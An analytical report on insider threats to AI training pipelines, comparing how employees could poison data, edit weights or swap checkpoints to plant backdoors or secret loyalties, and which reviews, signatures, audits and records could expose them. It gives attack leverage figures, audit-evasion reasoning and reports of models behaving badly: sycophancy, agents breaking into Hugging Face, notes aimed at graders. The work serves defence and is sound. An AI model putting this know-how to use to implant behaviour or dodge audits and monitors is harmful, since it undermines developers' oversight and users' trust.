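| Alteration | A few or many | The edit | Only if the edit came before the tests |
| Replacement | Potentially all | Separate training | Only if the swap came before the tests |

An altered or substituted model only has to last until the next update, but that update may also remove it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in roughly its first year, or about one every ten weeks. Each involved new post-training, which the company describes as starting from a pretrained base model. If an update starts from the base model again, it does not include any edit made to the previous release, and the insider has to make the change again.

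### How a candidate becomes a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company chose among versions of GPT-4o. Staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them into one candidate. The candidate went through four kinds of review:

- Offline evaluations scored it on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness.
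- Internal experts spent time talking to it, which OpenAI, like the Olmo team, calls a vibe check.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly concerned direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model, and the company looked at their ratings, preferences and usage.

Some developers also merge candidate checkpoints, as the Olmo team did after SFT. If they take a simple average of two sets of weights, an insider's edit to one set is halved in the merged model, and may or may not still be large enough to produce the intended behavior. An insider who can edit the weights after the merge avoids this reduction.

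None of the four reviews tests specifically for a backdoor. The offline and safety evaluations would find one only if a test prompt happened to contain the trigger. The A/B test covers more varied conversations, but strange answers to a few users would barely change company-wide averages. Expert testers have the best chance of noticing behavior that nobody planned to measure, if it appears in ordinary conversation.

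### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of a candidate that should have failed this process involved no known tampering. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model tried too hard to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fueling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably added to the sycophancy because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

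Before the launch, the people making the decision had conflicting evidence. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. No one had asked the testers to look specifically for sycophancy, and the company had no launch evaluation that measured it, although its researchers had been discussing the risk for some time.

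OpenAI launched the model because users responded well to it, and later called the launch the wrong decision. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks. That is a fair reading of OpenAI's account, but the testers' objection was vague, and a company would release very little if it delayed a release whenever someone disliked the tone. OpenAI does not say who made the final decision or how many people had to agree.

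The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so a very large number of users could have encountered the behavior in just a few days.

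An insider who favored a particular candidate could have made the same case for launch that OpenAI's staff made in good faith. The benchmarks were good, users were happy, and the doubts were hard to put into words. The episode also shows the weakness of testing changes one at a time, which Sanderson and colleagues demonstrated with deliberate poisoning.

The problem with GPT-4o was discovered quickly, as were the changes to Grok's prompt, but these cases are a poor guide to how long a backdoor would go unnoticed. A broad loyalty is more like the GPT-4o problem, because a tester who asked about several language schools might notice that the model kept praising one of them.

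OpenAI promised to treat behavior and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results were good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests and, in some cases, an earlier trial with volunteers. Giving testers more power to stop a release makes it harder for one person to push through a bad candidate. It could also let a tester block a good one, although others would presumably ask for reasons.

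### Which version did the evaluators test?

Evaluation results apply to the weights that evaluators tested, which may not be the weights that users get. A system card is a document about a model's capabilities, risks and testing that the developer publishes at release. According to Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, evaluations used the final snapshot (Anthropic's word for a checkpoint) with safeguards in place, unless the card specifies otherwise.

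For the most serious risks, Anthropic generally tests several snapshots during training. It bases its conclusion on the version it plans to release and the trend across earlier snapshots. In the automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities, it ran several snapshots of Opus 5 and a version trained without safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test.

Reporting the highest score guards against underestimating what a model can do. It is less useful for finding an alteration, because a clean result on an earlier snapshot doesn't rule out a later edit. If a behavior suddenly became common between two snapshots and no change in training explained it, someone might investigate. However, a backdoor would not show up without its trigger.

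A model can have influence before its public release because staff use early versions in their work. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it set aside 24 hours to test an early version's alignment before making it widely available inside the company, the first time it had done so. The version passed, and internal use began on February 24. An employee who altered that version after the review could have affected the code and data that colleagues produced with it, even if the company later released an unaltered snapshot.

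According to the same card, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision on how the model affects the company's overall risk assessment. Naming a decision-maker makes it clear who is responsible. But the officer depends on results that others have produced and summarized, so an insider on the evaluation team could influence the decision without having authority over it.

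### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

In November 2026, Zeng, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft showed that altering a model can require very little further training of the model and very little special understanding of how it stores its behavior. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), they edited fewer than ten neurons (small computing units inside the model) to make an agent issue a fixed command after a trigger. Their method, Lazarus, does not retrain the model, although its more precise version briefly tunes the edited neurons.

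The researchers tested the edit on three open models with 8 billion to 31 billion weights. In the smallest, changing seven neurons produced the command on at least 98.8 percent of test prompts with the trigger, and on none of about 2,100 prompts without it. Zero cases in 2,100 is still compatible with a true rate of about one in 700, and at that rate users of a popular product would soon see the command without the trigger. In a model with 27 billion weights, editing six neurons worked 51.0 percent of the time when the researchers fitted the edit to 23 examples, and 83.7 percent when they used about 2,400.

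Ordinary benchmarks gave little sign of the change. The clean version of the 27-billion-parameter model completed 41 of 88 command-line tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. On competition mathematics problems, the score fell from 61.7 percent to 57.5 percent in one edited version and 60.4 percent in the other. A careful evaluator might wonder about these drops but could easily attribute them to chance, since each model attempted each command-line task only once.

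These results show that alteration is feasible for a narrow kind of behavior. The number of edited neurons limits how many tokens the edit can produce, so an edit could add a fixed Welsh phrase but not the ability to hold a conversation in Welsh. A loyalty to the language school would be harder still to add, because it requires different answers in different conversations. The main tests measured whether the model predicted the command at a given point in a recorded session, not whether an agent working freely would run it. However, one short command can do a lot of damage if the agent has wide permissions.

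Zeng and colleagues name insiders with write access to weights as a threat to companies that develop their own models. Banerjee and Aarne consider data poisoning the primary route for tampering and give other routes lower priority. Lazarus is a reason to reconsider that ranking for insiders, because it avoids both the uncertainty of poisoning and the risk that later training will undo it. It may also require less expertise than its authors have. They report that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core idea autonomously in February 2026, so an employee with access to the weights but little knowledge of model internals might get much of the skill needed from an agent. Microsoft says it has not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

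### Finding the edit

The most dependable way to find such an edit is to compare the model with a clean copy. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said reliable detection requires the original, unmodified weights. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas such an edit makes large changes to a few. A laboratory is well placed to make the comparison if it has kept its earlier checkpoints and nobody has tampered with them.

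The researchers also tried to find the edits without a clean copy, using 114 edited models and 103 clean ones. The AI models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 inspected each one for up to two hours, and a separate statistical detector looked for unusual patterns in the weights. The researchers tested the detector on 66 models held back from its training.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Edited models judged clean | Clean models flagged |
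|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | 91.4% | 8.6% | 9.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% |

Astra gave no verdict on 99 percent of the clean models, so it could flag a model but almost never clear one. Opus 5.5 cleared most of the clean models but also 47 edited ones.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, criticized Microsoft for recommending AI auditors without publishing detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. His comments, in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, appear to concern the company's blog post, since the paper does give detection and false-positive rates. Those rates come from experiments, though, so his point that nobody has shown how the scanners perform in routine use still stands.

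He also raised a more serious objection, that catching experimental edits does not prove a scanner would catch an attacker who had designed around it. All 114 edited models came from three base models and one family of edits, and the detector was trained on close relatives of the models it was tested on. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how well it would detect other kinds of edits.

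The 9.7 percent false-positive rate is also uncertain, because it comes from a test of only 31 clean models, three of which were wrongly flagged. If the rate is right, whether it is tolerable depends on who is scanning. If a website hosted thousands of models and one in 1,000 had such an edit, only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. A laboratory that releases a few models a year could investigate every alarm by comparing the suspect weights with its saved copies.

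Even a perfect comparison shows only what changed between the two copies. If the Welsh switch was already in the earlier checkpoint, both copies would contain it and the comparison would not reveal it. Poisoned data works through ordinary training, which changes weights broadly, so its effects would probably not stand out as a few large differences.

### What hashes and signatures prove

To check only whether a file has changed, a company can compare short strings called digests instead of billions of weights. A hash function computes a digest from a file of any size. SHA-256, a common one, produces digests of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Finding another file with the same digest is infeasible in practice.

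Suppose a team evaluates a checkpoint and records its digest, and an employee then edits seven neurons. Before loading the file, the system that runs the model computes the digest again, finds that it doesn't match, and rejects the file. The check catches any change, from a small edit to a complete replacement, regardless of what triggers the altered behavior. It fails if the system doesn't run it, or runs it once and then loads a different file.

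Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that a matching digest proves only that a file is identical to the one the expected digest was computed from. The value of a match as evidence of origin therefore depends on how the company authenticates the expected digest. An employee who can overwrite both the weights and the recorded digest can make them match again.

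A digital signature addresses this weakness. The signer uses a secret key to sign the digest, and anyone with the corresponding public key can verify the signature. The employee can still replace the weights, but cannot produce a valid signature for them without the secret key. The protection depends on who controls that key, because an executive or engineer who can use it alone can sign an altered model.

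A valid signature also doesn't prove that a model is the one approved for release. If a company signs every candidate, the rejected ones will have valid signatures too. To catch someone who substitutes one of them, the system has to check that the model's digest matches that of the approved release.

Legitimate changes complicate the check. A developer may convert the weights to a less precise format to make the model cheaper to run, which produces a new file and a new digest. Someone then has to confirm that the conversion did nothing else. Merging raises the same problem, but a colleague can repeat the merge from signed copies of the original candidates and compare the results, which takes much less computation than retraining the candidates. Zeng and colleagues recommend signed records of a model's origins, its relationship to earlier versions and any later fine-tuning. These records would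 narrow down where an unexplained change happened.

Hashes and signatures can't reveal what a model learned before someone signed it. If the employee had made the edit on Sunday, Monday's digest would have been computed from the altered model, and every later check would pass. The checks would also pass if 250 documents in the pretraining corpus had given the model a backdoor. Zeng and colleagues note that a signature establishes who signed a model and whether it has changed since, but not whether it is safe.

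If an insider promotes a candidate because it contains an implant, checking the model's digest and signature will not reveal this. Both will be correct, because the company really did train, test and approve that model. Any evidence would have to come from the evaluation results, the rejected candidates and a record of who argued for which candidate.

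## What review does each stage get, and what would make tampering visible?

Developers describe far more review for reinforcement learning and the release decision than for the datasets used earlier in training. Most existing controls guard against weight theft or misbehaving agents, and an employee who edited a dataset might never trigger one. The controls most likely to expose such an edit, including permanent records of who changed what, are mostly still plans or recommendations.

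### What developers have documented

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one phase to the next. All training happens in the research phase, so the rule requires a review after training but not between training stages such as SFT and reinforcement learning.

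Of the training stages, OpenAI has said most about reinforcement learning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes and pass anything worrying to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 percent to the cost of the computation it covers. It checks whether the model is gaining unauthorized access, stealing data, behaving destructively or trying to bypass safeguards. It does not check for the same conduct by the staff who set the model's tasks.

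On September 29, 2026, OpenAI published guidelines that come closer to addressing tampering. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, they recommend that both AI agents and people check training datasets, and that developers keep agents' transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning. OpenAI called safety cases (structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use) an "aspirational north star". By November it said it had introduced them, but that doesn't mean it had adopted every recommendation.

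Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes an extra check on post-training data that the company no longer runs routinely. Anthropic compared a sample of this data, and of its reinforcement learning rewards, with the constitution that sets out how its models should behave. The comparison found nothing that existing reviews were not already catching, and a recent repeat flagged nothing.

Some measures apply to more than one stage. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that it protected model weights partly through two-party authorization, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. OpenAI has reduced standing privileges, meaning access that employees keep whether or not they need it. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) includes the goal of having central records of all the company's critical development work by January 1, 2027.

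The table puts these measures beside what is known about Olmo and what Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

| Stage | In use | Planned or recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Olmo: quality filters, removal of duplicates | Banerjee and Aarne: known-bad samples to test the filters |
| Mid-training | Olmo: trials of candidate mixes, searches for benchmark questions | Banerjee and Aarne: a record of which model wrote each synthetic document |
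| SFT and preference data | Anthropic: existing reviews, with an extra sample check now only occasional | Banerjee and Aarne: closer checks on data from vendors |
| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI: automatic monitoring of runs that use tools. Anthropic: review of repaired environments | OpenAI: checks of training datasets, transcripts that nobody can overwrite |
| Final checkpoint | OpenAI and Anthropic: capability and safety tests. OpenAI: safety review before wider use | Banerjee and Aarne: approval of deployment by more than one person |
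| All stages | Anthropic: two-party authorization to protect weights. OpenAI: fewer standing privileges | Anthropic: central records of critical work |

The first two rows depend on Olmo, but a large company may filter its pretraining data just as carefully without telling anyone how. Companies also tend to write most about whatever has worried them recently. Before August 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on their reinforcement-learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It widened the monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

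### Protection against theft is not protection against tampering

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it also limits how much data can leave its network, controls which software staff can run, and has formal procedures for changing systems. It said these protections are meant to secure weights against non-state attackers.

A limit on outgoing data helps protect against weight theft because the weights are large. A model with 32 billion weights is about 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thief limited to one gigabyte an hour would need more than two and a half days to copy it out. The limit would not affect an employee who edited a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) file.

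OpenAI's sandboxes have a similar limitation. The company trains frontier models without live internet access, on isolated virtual machines, and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. These measures contain the model, but they do little to prevent tampering by an engineer who has permission to change the tasks inside the sandbox.

Approval by a second person is more useful, because it can protect against both theft and tampering. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommends it for every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models. Under that design, nobody has permanent access to the most important systems. An employee who needs access asks a coworker, gives a business reason, and gets it for a limited time. Anthropic says large technology companies already use this approach widely.

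However, a colleague who gives an engineer two hours of access to the SFT data does not have to review what the engineer does with it. To catch the Welsh switch, the colleague would have to see the new examples before the model trained on them.

In February 2026, Anthropic considered some projects aimed more directly at its own staff, including continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles, software that flags unusual user activity, and a system that lets researchers use models only through an interface, without access to the raw weights. In April it chose two of the others: a trial of extreme security practices and a method for verifying which weights produced an answer. The roadmap leaves out details that could help attackers, so the company may be pursuing some of the rejected ideas elsewhere.

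### Which data gets checked less?

There is a reasonable case against Banerjee and Aarne's suspicion that companies vet post-training data less carefully than pretraining data. Nobody is likely to read a given pretraining document, because it is one of billions, but SFT datasets are small enough for people to read a sample.

The two views are partly about different things. If reviewers read 1,000 random items from each of three Olmo datasets, they would have about a 1 in 236,000 chance of seeing any particular mid-training document, compared with about 1 in 2,250 for an SFT example and 1 in 200 for a preference pair. Equal effort therefore gives each item much more scrutiny in the later datasets. Banerjee and Aarne could still be right if companies put much less effort into reviewing those datasets, or if reviewers trust the data more because it came from colleagues.

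No one has published a measurement that would decide between them. Anthropic's admission that it built training environments faster than it could vet them supports Banerjee and Aarne for one kind of post-training material, but it gives no comparison with pretraining.

The clean result from Anthropic's sample check is weak evidence against subtle tampering, because the company designed the check to find egregious conflicts with the constitution that Claude itself could detect. The check might catch a loyalty that favored one language school in obvious terms, but it probably wouldn't flag a few examples of the Welsh switch, even if the sample included them, because answering in Welsh isn't egregious. A clean result could also mean that the check doesn't work.

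A developer could test this directly by planting the same kind of known-bad example at each stage and counting how many the normal review catches. If reviewers caught 18 out of 20 in one dataset and 6 out of 20 in another, the developer would learn more than from either argument. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the US government organize similar exercises on a larger scale, with private security companies trying to poison frontier models. These exercises could also test combinations of changes at different stages, as Sanderson and colleagues did.

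### What honest mistakes show about review

The training errors that developers have disclosed give a rough idea of how long review takes when nobody is trying to hide anything.

| Mistake | Visible effect | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| Chat markers in Olmo's mid-training data | A benchmark score fell to 0 | Small tests |
| Notes to "the reviewer" from Claude Mythos Preview | Odd text in unrelated tasks | Three days of discarded training |
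| Goblins in OpenAI's models | An odd word in some conversations | Several public releases |
| Grader code with access to Claude's private reasoning | None that was obvious in the answers | Three models |

In these four cases, the less an error changed the model's ordinary output, the longer it lasted. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and they include only errors that somebody eventually found. But the pattern makes sense, since people start investigating when they see something odd. A backdoor would belong near the bottom of the table because it leaves ordinary output mostly unchanged.

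A deliberate implant would be harder to find than these mistakes. The grader error affected about 8 percent of training episodes, while the experiments with simple backdoors used far smaller shares of the data. An insider would also have good reason to hide the implant from colleagues, whereas engineers who discover an honest mistake have good reason to explain it.

Developers can often write a rule to prevent a mistake they understand. For example, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend that automatic graders not see a model's reasoning, which addresses the kind of error Anthropic disclosed. A program can enforce that rule by checking what each grader receives. No comparable rule exists for a trigger nobody has seen yet, so for implants it makes more sense to control who can change a model and to keep evidence of each change.

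### Plan C: audit the finished model

Tom Davidson, who wrote the research note on data poisoning for Forethought, distinguishes three levels of protection that a company might have:

- **Plan C.** The company audits the trained model, by testing its answers and examining its internal workings.
- **Plan B.** It also prevents anyone from replacing a widely deployed model's weights or prompt.
- **Plan A.** It does all of this and tracks all the training data in a record that nobody can tamper with.

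In January 2026, Davidson suspected that frontier companies were at Plan C. The plan labels describe security, so a company could have excellent audits and still be at the lowest level.

At the time, he thought testing a model's answers could probably catch a secret loyalty. This now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties, since Lamerton and Roger trained models with some that such tests missed. Banerjee and Aarne expect these tests to miss backdoors too. They put more hope in methods that examine the model's weights and internal activity. But they acknowledge that a thorough search takes a lot of computation in a model with hundreds of billions of weights, and that an attacker could design an implant to evade it.

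They recommend running both kinds of audit on checkpoints throughout development, which would help narrow down the source of an implant. If an audit found the Welsh switch after SFT but not before, investigators could start with the SFT data. But the earlier result would be useful only if that audit could have found the switch. Running many more audits would also cost many times as much.

More audits also give more employees a chance to learn how the audits work. An insider who could repeatedly test a model against the company's audit would have a large advantage over one who had a single attempt. Davidson suggests that companies may need to keep some details of their audits from most staff.

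He proposes experiments to find out how much this matters. A team of attackers tries to implant a behavior, and a team of defenders tries to detect it. The defenders first commit to a set of methods, and the attackers keep trying until they succeed. Then the attackers' method stays fixed while the defenders improve theirs. If the defenders still can't detect the behavior, the researchers give them one extra advantage at a time, such as secrecy about their methods, to learn which security measures are worth paying for.

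Davidson wants to test a defense in which defenders train ten known triggers into a model and then train all ten out, hoping that this also removes an eleventh they don't know about. Results on whether later training removes backdoors are mixed, so there is little reason to assume that this would work.

### Plan B: stop anyone from swapping the model

An audit is of little use if someone can replace the model afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne's main remedy combines a chain of signed checkpoints with a rule for deployment. Under that rule, several people must authorize a deployment, and someone independent must confirm that the deployed model matches the approved one. They also want a log of who approved the model, what tests it went through and how it should behave.

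Anthropic has moved in this direction since Davidson wrote. By the end of September 2026 it had a prototype that ran on its production systems and checked that the model's outputs came from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all the tokens that pass between its internal systems. The signatures have already caught one fault, which Anthropic describes as extremely rare and benign. The result is small, but it illustrates how this kind of check can find a fault without anyone knowing what kind to look for, because it compares the output with what it should be.

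Anthropic's prototype is not yet Plan B. Anthropic has described it only as a check on weights, while Davidson's definition also covers a changed prompt. This matters because the changes to Grok's instructions needed no access to the weights. A company would need a separate control for the instructions its model receives.

The same approach is much harder to use during training because the model changes with every update, so there is no single correct digest to compare it with. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the weights, the data batch and other details at each update, but they expect storage to be a serious obstacle. For a model with 32 billion weights trained over 100,000 updates, the weights alone would take up about 6.4 million gigabytes.

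If training were repeatable, so that the same data and settings always produced exactly the same weights, an auditor could rerun part of it from a saved checkpoint and see whether the result matched. At present, training normally produces slightly different weights each time, so a small difference doesn't prove that anyone interfered. Banerjee and Aarne say repeatable training needs more research.

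**Time needed for a second approval.** The main drawback of two-person approval is the time it takes. If 100 employees each make five changes a week and a colleague spends 15 minutes checking each one, the checking takes 125 hours a week, which is about three people's work. If AI agents let the same employees make ten times as many changes, the checking would take more than 30 people.

The temptation would be to approve changes without reading them, and careless approval is probably a bigger weakness than a second malicious employee. Suppose 1 percent of colleagues would knowingly help an insider, and an honest colleague misses a bad change with probability *m*. The chance that a randomly chosen colleague approves it is

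0.01 + 0.99 × m

If honest colleagues miss half of such changes, the insider succeeds about 50 percent of the time, and accomplices account for hardly any of those successes. If they miss a tenth, the success rate falls to about 11 percent. An insider who could choose the approver would succeed more often, which is a reason to have someone else assign the reviews.

### Plan A: record everything the model trains on

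Suppose a company stores each finished SFT file on a system that lets people add files but never change or delete them, and records the file's digest. An employee who wants to add the Welsh switch has to create a new version, and the system records their name, the time and whoever approved it. Before training starts, a program checks that the data has the expected digest. If a user reports the strange behavior six months later, an investigator can search the file for Welsh and find out who added it.

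Banerjee and Aarne say such a search would be possible with records of every filter and edit applied to the data, the source address and collection date of each web page, and the model that wrote any synthetic text. They also want vendors to be able to prove where their data came from and who handled it, though they say nobody has yet worked out a good way to do this.

Storing the text would be relatively cheap. At about four bytes per token, Olmo's 6 trillion tokens of pretraining data would take up around 24,000 gigabytes, less than half a percent of the storage needed for the weights in the earlier example. The bigger problem is that researchers constantly try new filters and mixtures of data, and their work would be disrupted if each trial needed a record and perhaps an approval. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many of their proposals would slow staff down so much that companies won't adopt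 them unless someone makes them easier to use.

A complete record of reinforcement learning would include the tasks, the model's responses, their scores and the version of the grader that assigned those scores. Keeping transcripts that nobody can overwrite, as OpenAI recommends, would provide part of this record.

Anthropic's planned central records are the closest thing to Plan A that any of these companies has announced. The company wants them partly to be confident that insiders, attackers or AI models haven't manipulated its training. It intends to have AI systems search the records for concerning behavior by people and other AI systems. These could read far more than human staff, but the searching model might itself have an implant. Davidson worries that an insider with a trigger that removes a model's safety restraints could take over the models meant to report the attack.

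The timing is tight. Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate or greatly accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then. The target date for the records is January 1, 2027, but the target for its main effort to harden internal systems against attacks on weights and training is July 1. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes roadmap goals as public targets that the company will grade itself against, not as hard commitments.

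Davidson thinks it more likely than not that companies will have reached Plan A by the time an implant could cause a catastrophe, because capable AI would help them build the record-keeping. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, though, he considers Plan B more likely. He would therefore give about 55 percent of additional research effort to defenses for companies at Plan B and about 40 percent to defenses for those at Plan A.

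Even perfect records of who supplied each training file don't guarantee that an investigator could identify the poisoned ones. Banerjee and Aarne cite Phantom Transfer, an attack whose poisoned examples a model failed to filter out even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. In another experiment, a model learned a backdoor although neither the trigger nor the behavior appeared in its training data.

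A list of files and names is still a good place to start. Methods for tracing a behavior back to particular training examples are at an early stage, and they can't work on data the company no longer has. The records might also deter employees who believe someone could later apply a better method to old data.

### Who checks the filters?

A filter is a program that employees maintain, so an insider could weaken it instead of tampering with the data. Banerjee and Aarne propose planting known-bad samples that the filter should catch. If it normally catches about 90 out of 100 and one month catches only 60, someone should find out what changed. The samples must be removed before training, and the people who maintain the filter shouldn't know which ones they are. The test is also weak evidence of whether the filter catches kinds of poison that don't resemble the samples.

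Another proposal is to divide knowledge of the filters so that no single employee understands the whole system. One team might work on spam, for example, and another on hidden messages. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that teams that can't discuss their work may build worse filters, and that the few people who do understand the whole system become more powerful.

Secrecy within a company also makes it harder for colleagues to notice a problem. Anthropic gives the full version of its safety roadmap to all full-time employees, but removes some details from the public version, partly to keep information about its protections from attackers. Sharing the full version lets staff see whether the company is keeping its promises, but it also lets any insider among them see what protections are planned. That trade-off seems reasonable for general goals, since many people have to work on them. The case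 for secrecy is stronger for the planted samples, because they stop working once an insider knows what they are.

### Executives and the law

Approval rules are weakest against the people who can change them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers be able to show that even a malicious insider with the highest access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. The policy says this will probably require controls on everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own.

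Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This gives an outside body some view of what executives do. But to detect an implant that an executive had ordered, the committee would need evidence that didn't pass through that executive, such as logs that nobody in the company could edit.

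California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act give developers new duties, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covers frontier models under both laws. Its risk process applies to models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models in internal use, where the risk comes from circumventing oversight. Because the process starts with a model already in use, it would cover an employee's edit to a training set only through the edit's effect on such a model.

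It is also uncertain how US law would treat an employee caught tampering. Banerjee and Aarne say that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies if a foreign government is involved, and that prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in other cases. As far as they know, no court has decided whether the second law covers an employee who subverts a model using authorized access. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a particular person made the change on purpose, which would be difficult if the company kept no record of who edited the data.

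## Which stage gives an insider the most leverage?

An insider probably has the most leverage at the final checkpoint, if they can alter or replace the weights and nobody compares the released version with the approved one. A reliable comparison removes most of that advantage and makes the data for SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning the better target. This ranking assumes an engineer who wants a simple backdoor in one release, and it changes for other aims and other positions in the company.

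In the table, "measured" means researchers tested the point in an experiment, usually on models much smaller than frontier ones. "Reported" means a developer described it, and "judged" means it is an estimate.

| Stage | People who can change it | Review | Persistence | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | About 70 data contributors at one large company (reported) | Quality filters, removal of duplicates (reported) | Some simple backdoors survived post-training, others did not (measured) | 250 documents gave a simple backdoor (measured) |
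| Mid-training | Roughly 40 to 105 (judged) | Trials of mixes, searches for benchmark questions (reported) | Slightly less training to survive than in pretraining (judged) | Somewhat more than pretraining (judged) |
| SFT and preference data | 45 to 185, including reinforcement learning (judged) | Existing reviews, occasional sample checks (reported) | Clean preference training removed some SFT backdoors (measured) | 50 to 90 SFT examples gave a simple backdoor (measured) |
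| Reinforcement learning | Part of the same 45 to 185 (judged) | Automatic monitoring, review of environments (reported) | No later training in Olmo's pipeline (reported) | 200 tasks gave a simple backdoor (measured) |
| Final checkpoint | Unknown, with seven and nine evaluators in two small projects (reported) | Capability and safety tests, safety review (reported) | Lasts at least until the next update (judged) | Editing fewer than ten neurons added a fixed command (measured) |

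Nobody has published the number of people with write access at any stage, so the first column is based on contributor lists. The review column shows the review developers say they do, and there are no figures for how often it would catch an implant.

The numbers in the last column are hard to compare because the models, behaviors and size of each poisoned item differed. Two experiments did compare stages on the same models. Guo and colleagues found that SFT needed fewer poisoned examples than reinforcement learning, and Sanderson and colleagues found that poisoned preference data had more effect than poisoned SFT data. Every measured figure for leverage concerns a narrow behavior, so the column provides little evidence about loyalties.

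### Published rankings

In 2025 Banerjee rated how plausibly an attacker could use various routes to give a model a secret loyalty. The ratings are his judgments, and he did not test them.

| Route | Where it acts | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned pretraining data | Pretraining | Low |
| Fine-tuning on examples of the hidden behavior | SFT | Medium |
| Innocuous-looking text from a model that already has the loyalty | SFT | Medium |
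| Human feedback | Preference data, reinforcement learning | Low |
| AI feedback | Reinforcement learning | High |
| Automatically checked tasks | Reinforcement learning | Low |
| A readable instruction in the system prompt | After training | Low |
| A concealed instruction in the system prompt | After training | High |
| An AI agent that researches new methods | Any stage | Very high |

Banerjee rated pretraining low partly because he thought a model at that stage would not be capable enough to adopt a sophisticated loyalty. Later training might also remove the loyalty, and colleagues would have more time to find it. He acknowledged that a model might pick up a basic loyalty in pretraining and develop it into a sophisticated one once it could reflect on its own goals.

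For SFT, he started from the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, in which a simple backdoor took about 10 million tokens. Training on that much data would have cost about $30 on a commercial fine-tuning service. If a sophisticated loyalty took 100 times as much data, it would still cost only $3,000. He therefore thought the main obstacle was getting the company to adopt the altered model as its main one, so the choice of checkpoint matters even for an implant added during fine-tuning.

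The highest-rated method, using an AI agent to work out how to implant a loyalty, isn't tied to any stage. If an agent can do this, the insider's own skill and the stage they know best matter less, but it still matters which data and weights the insider or the agent can change.

Banerjee and Aarne also consider post-training a better stage to attack than pretraining for someone with inside access. They say pretraining poisoning is uncertain, suspect that post-training gets lighter vetting, and point out that an insider can study the filters. But they add that simple methods leave readable trigger patterns in the data, which makes these attacks somewhat easier to detect.

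Banerjee and Aarne give direct changes to the weights a lower priority because crude damage is easy to spot. Weights set to zero are obvious, and adding random noise makes the model predict text much worse than expected from the company's logs. This reasoning works well for sabotage but less well for the small, targeted edits that Zeng and colleagues demonstrated, which barely changed benchmark scores. Banerjee and Aarne make an exception for replacing the whole model, which worries them.

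In a January 2026 research note for Forethought, Davidson ranks replacement first wherever a company doesn't prevent it. He would still devote only about 5 percent of additional research effort to this situation. He considers replacement a pure security problem that machine-learning research can't solve, so the small share doesn't mean he thinks the risk is small.

These positions disagree less than they seem to. Banerjee rated ways to give a model a loyalty, while his later report with Aarne also covers simple backdoors and sabotage, and includes outsiders who can't reach the weights. Davidson describes someone who can reach them. A company could reasonably accept all three positions and conclude that it should first stop people from replacing its models, then protect its post-training data.

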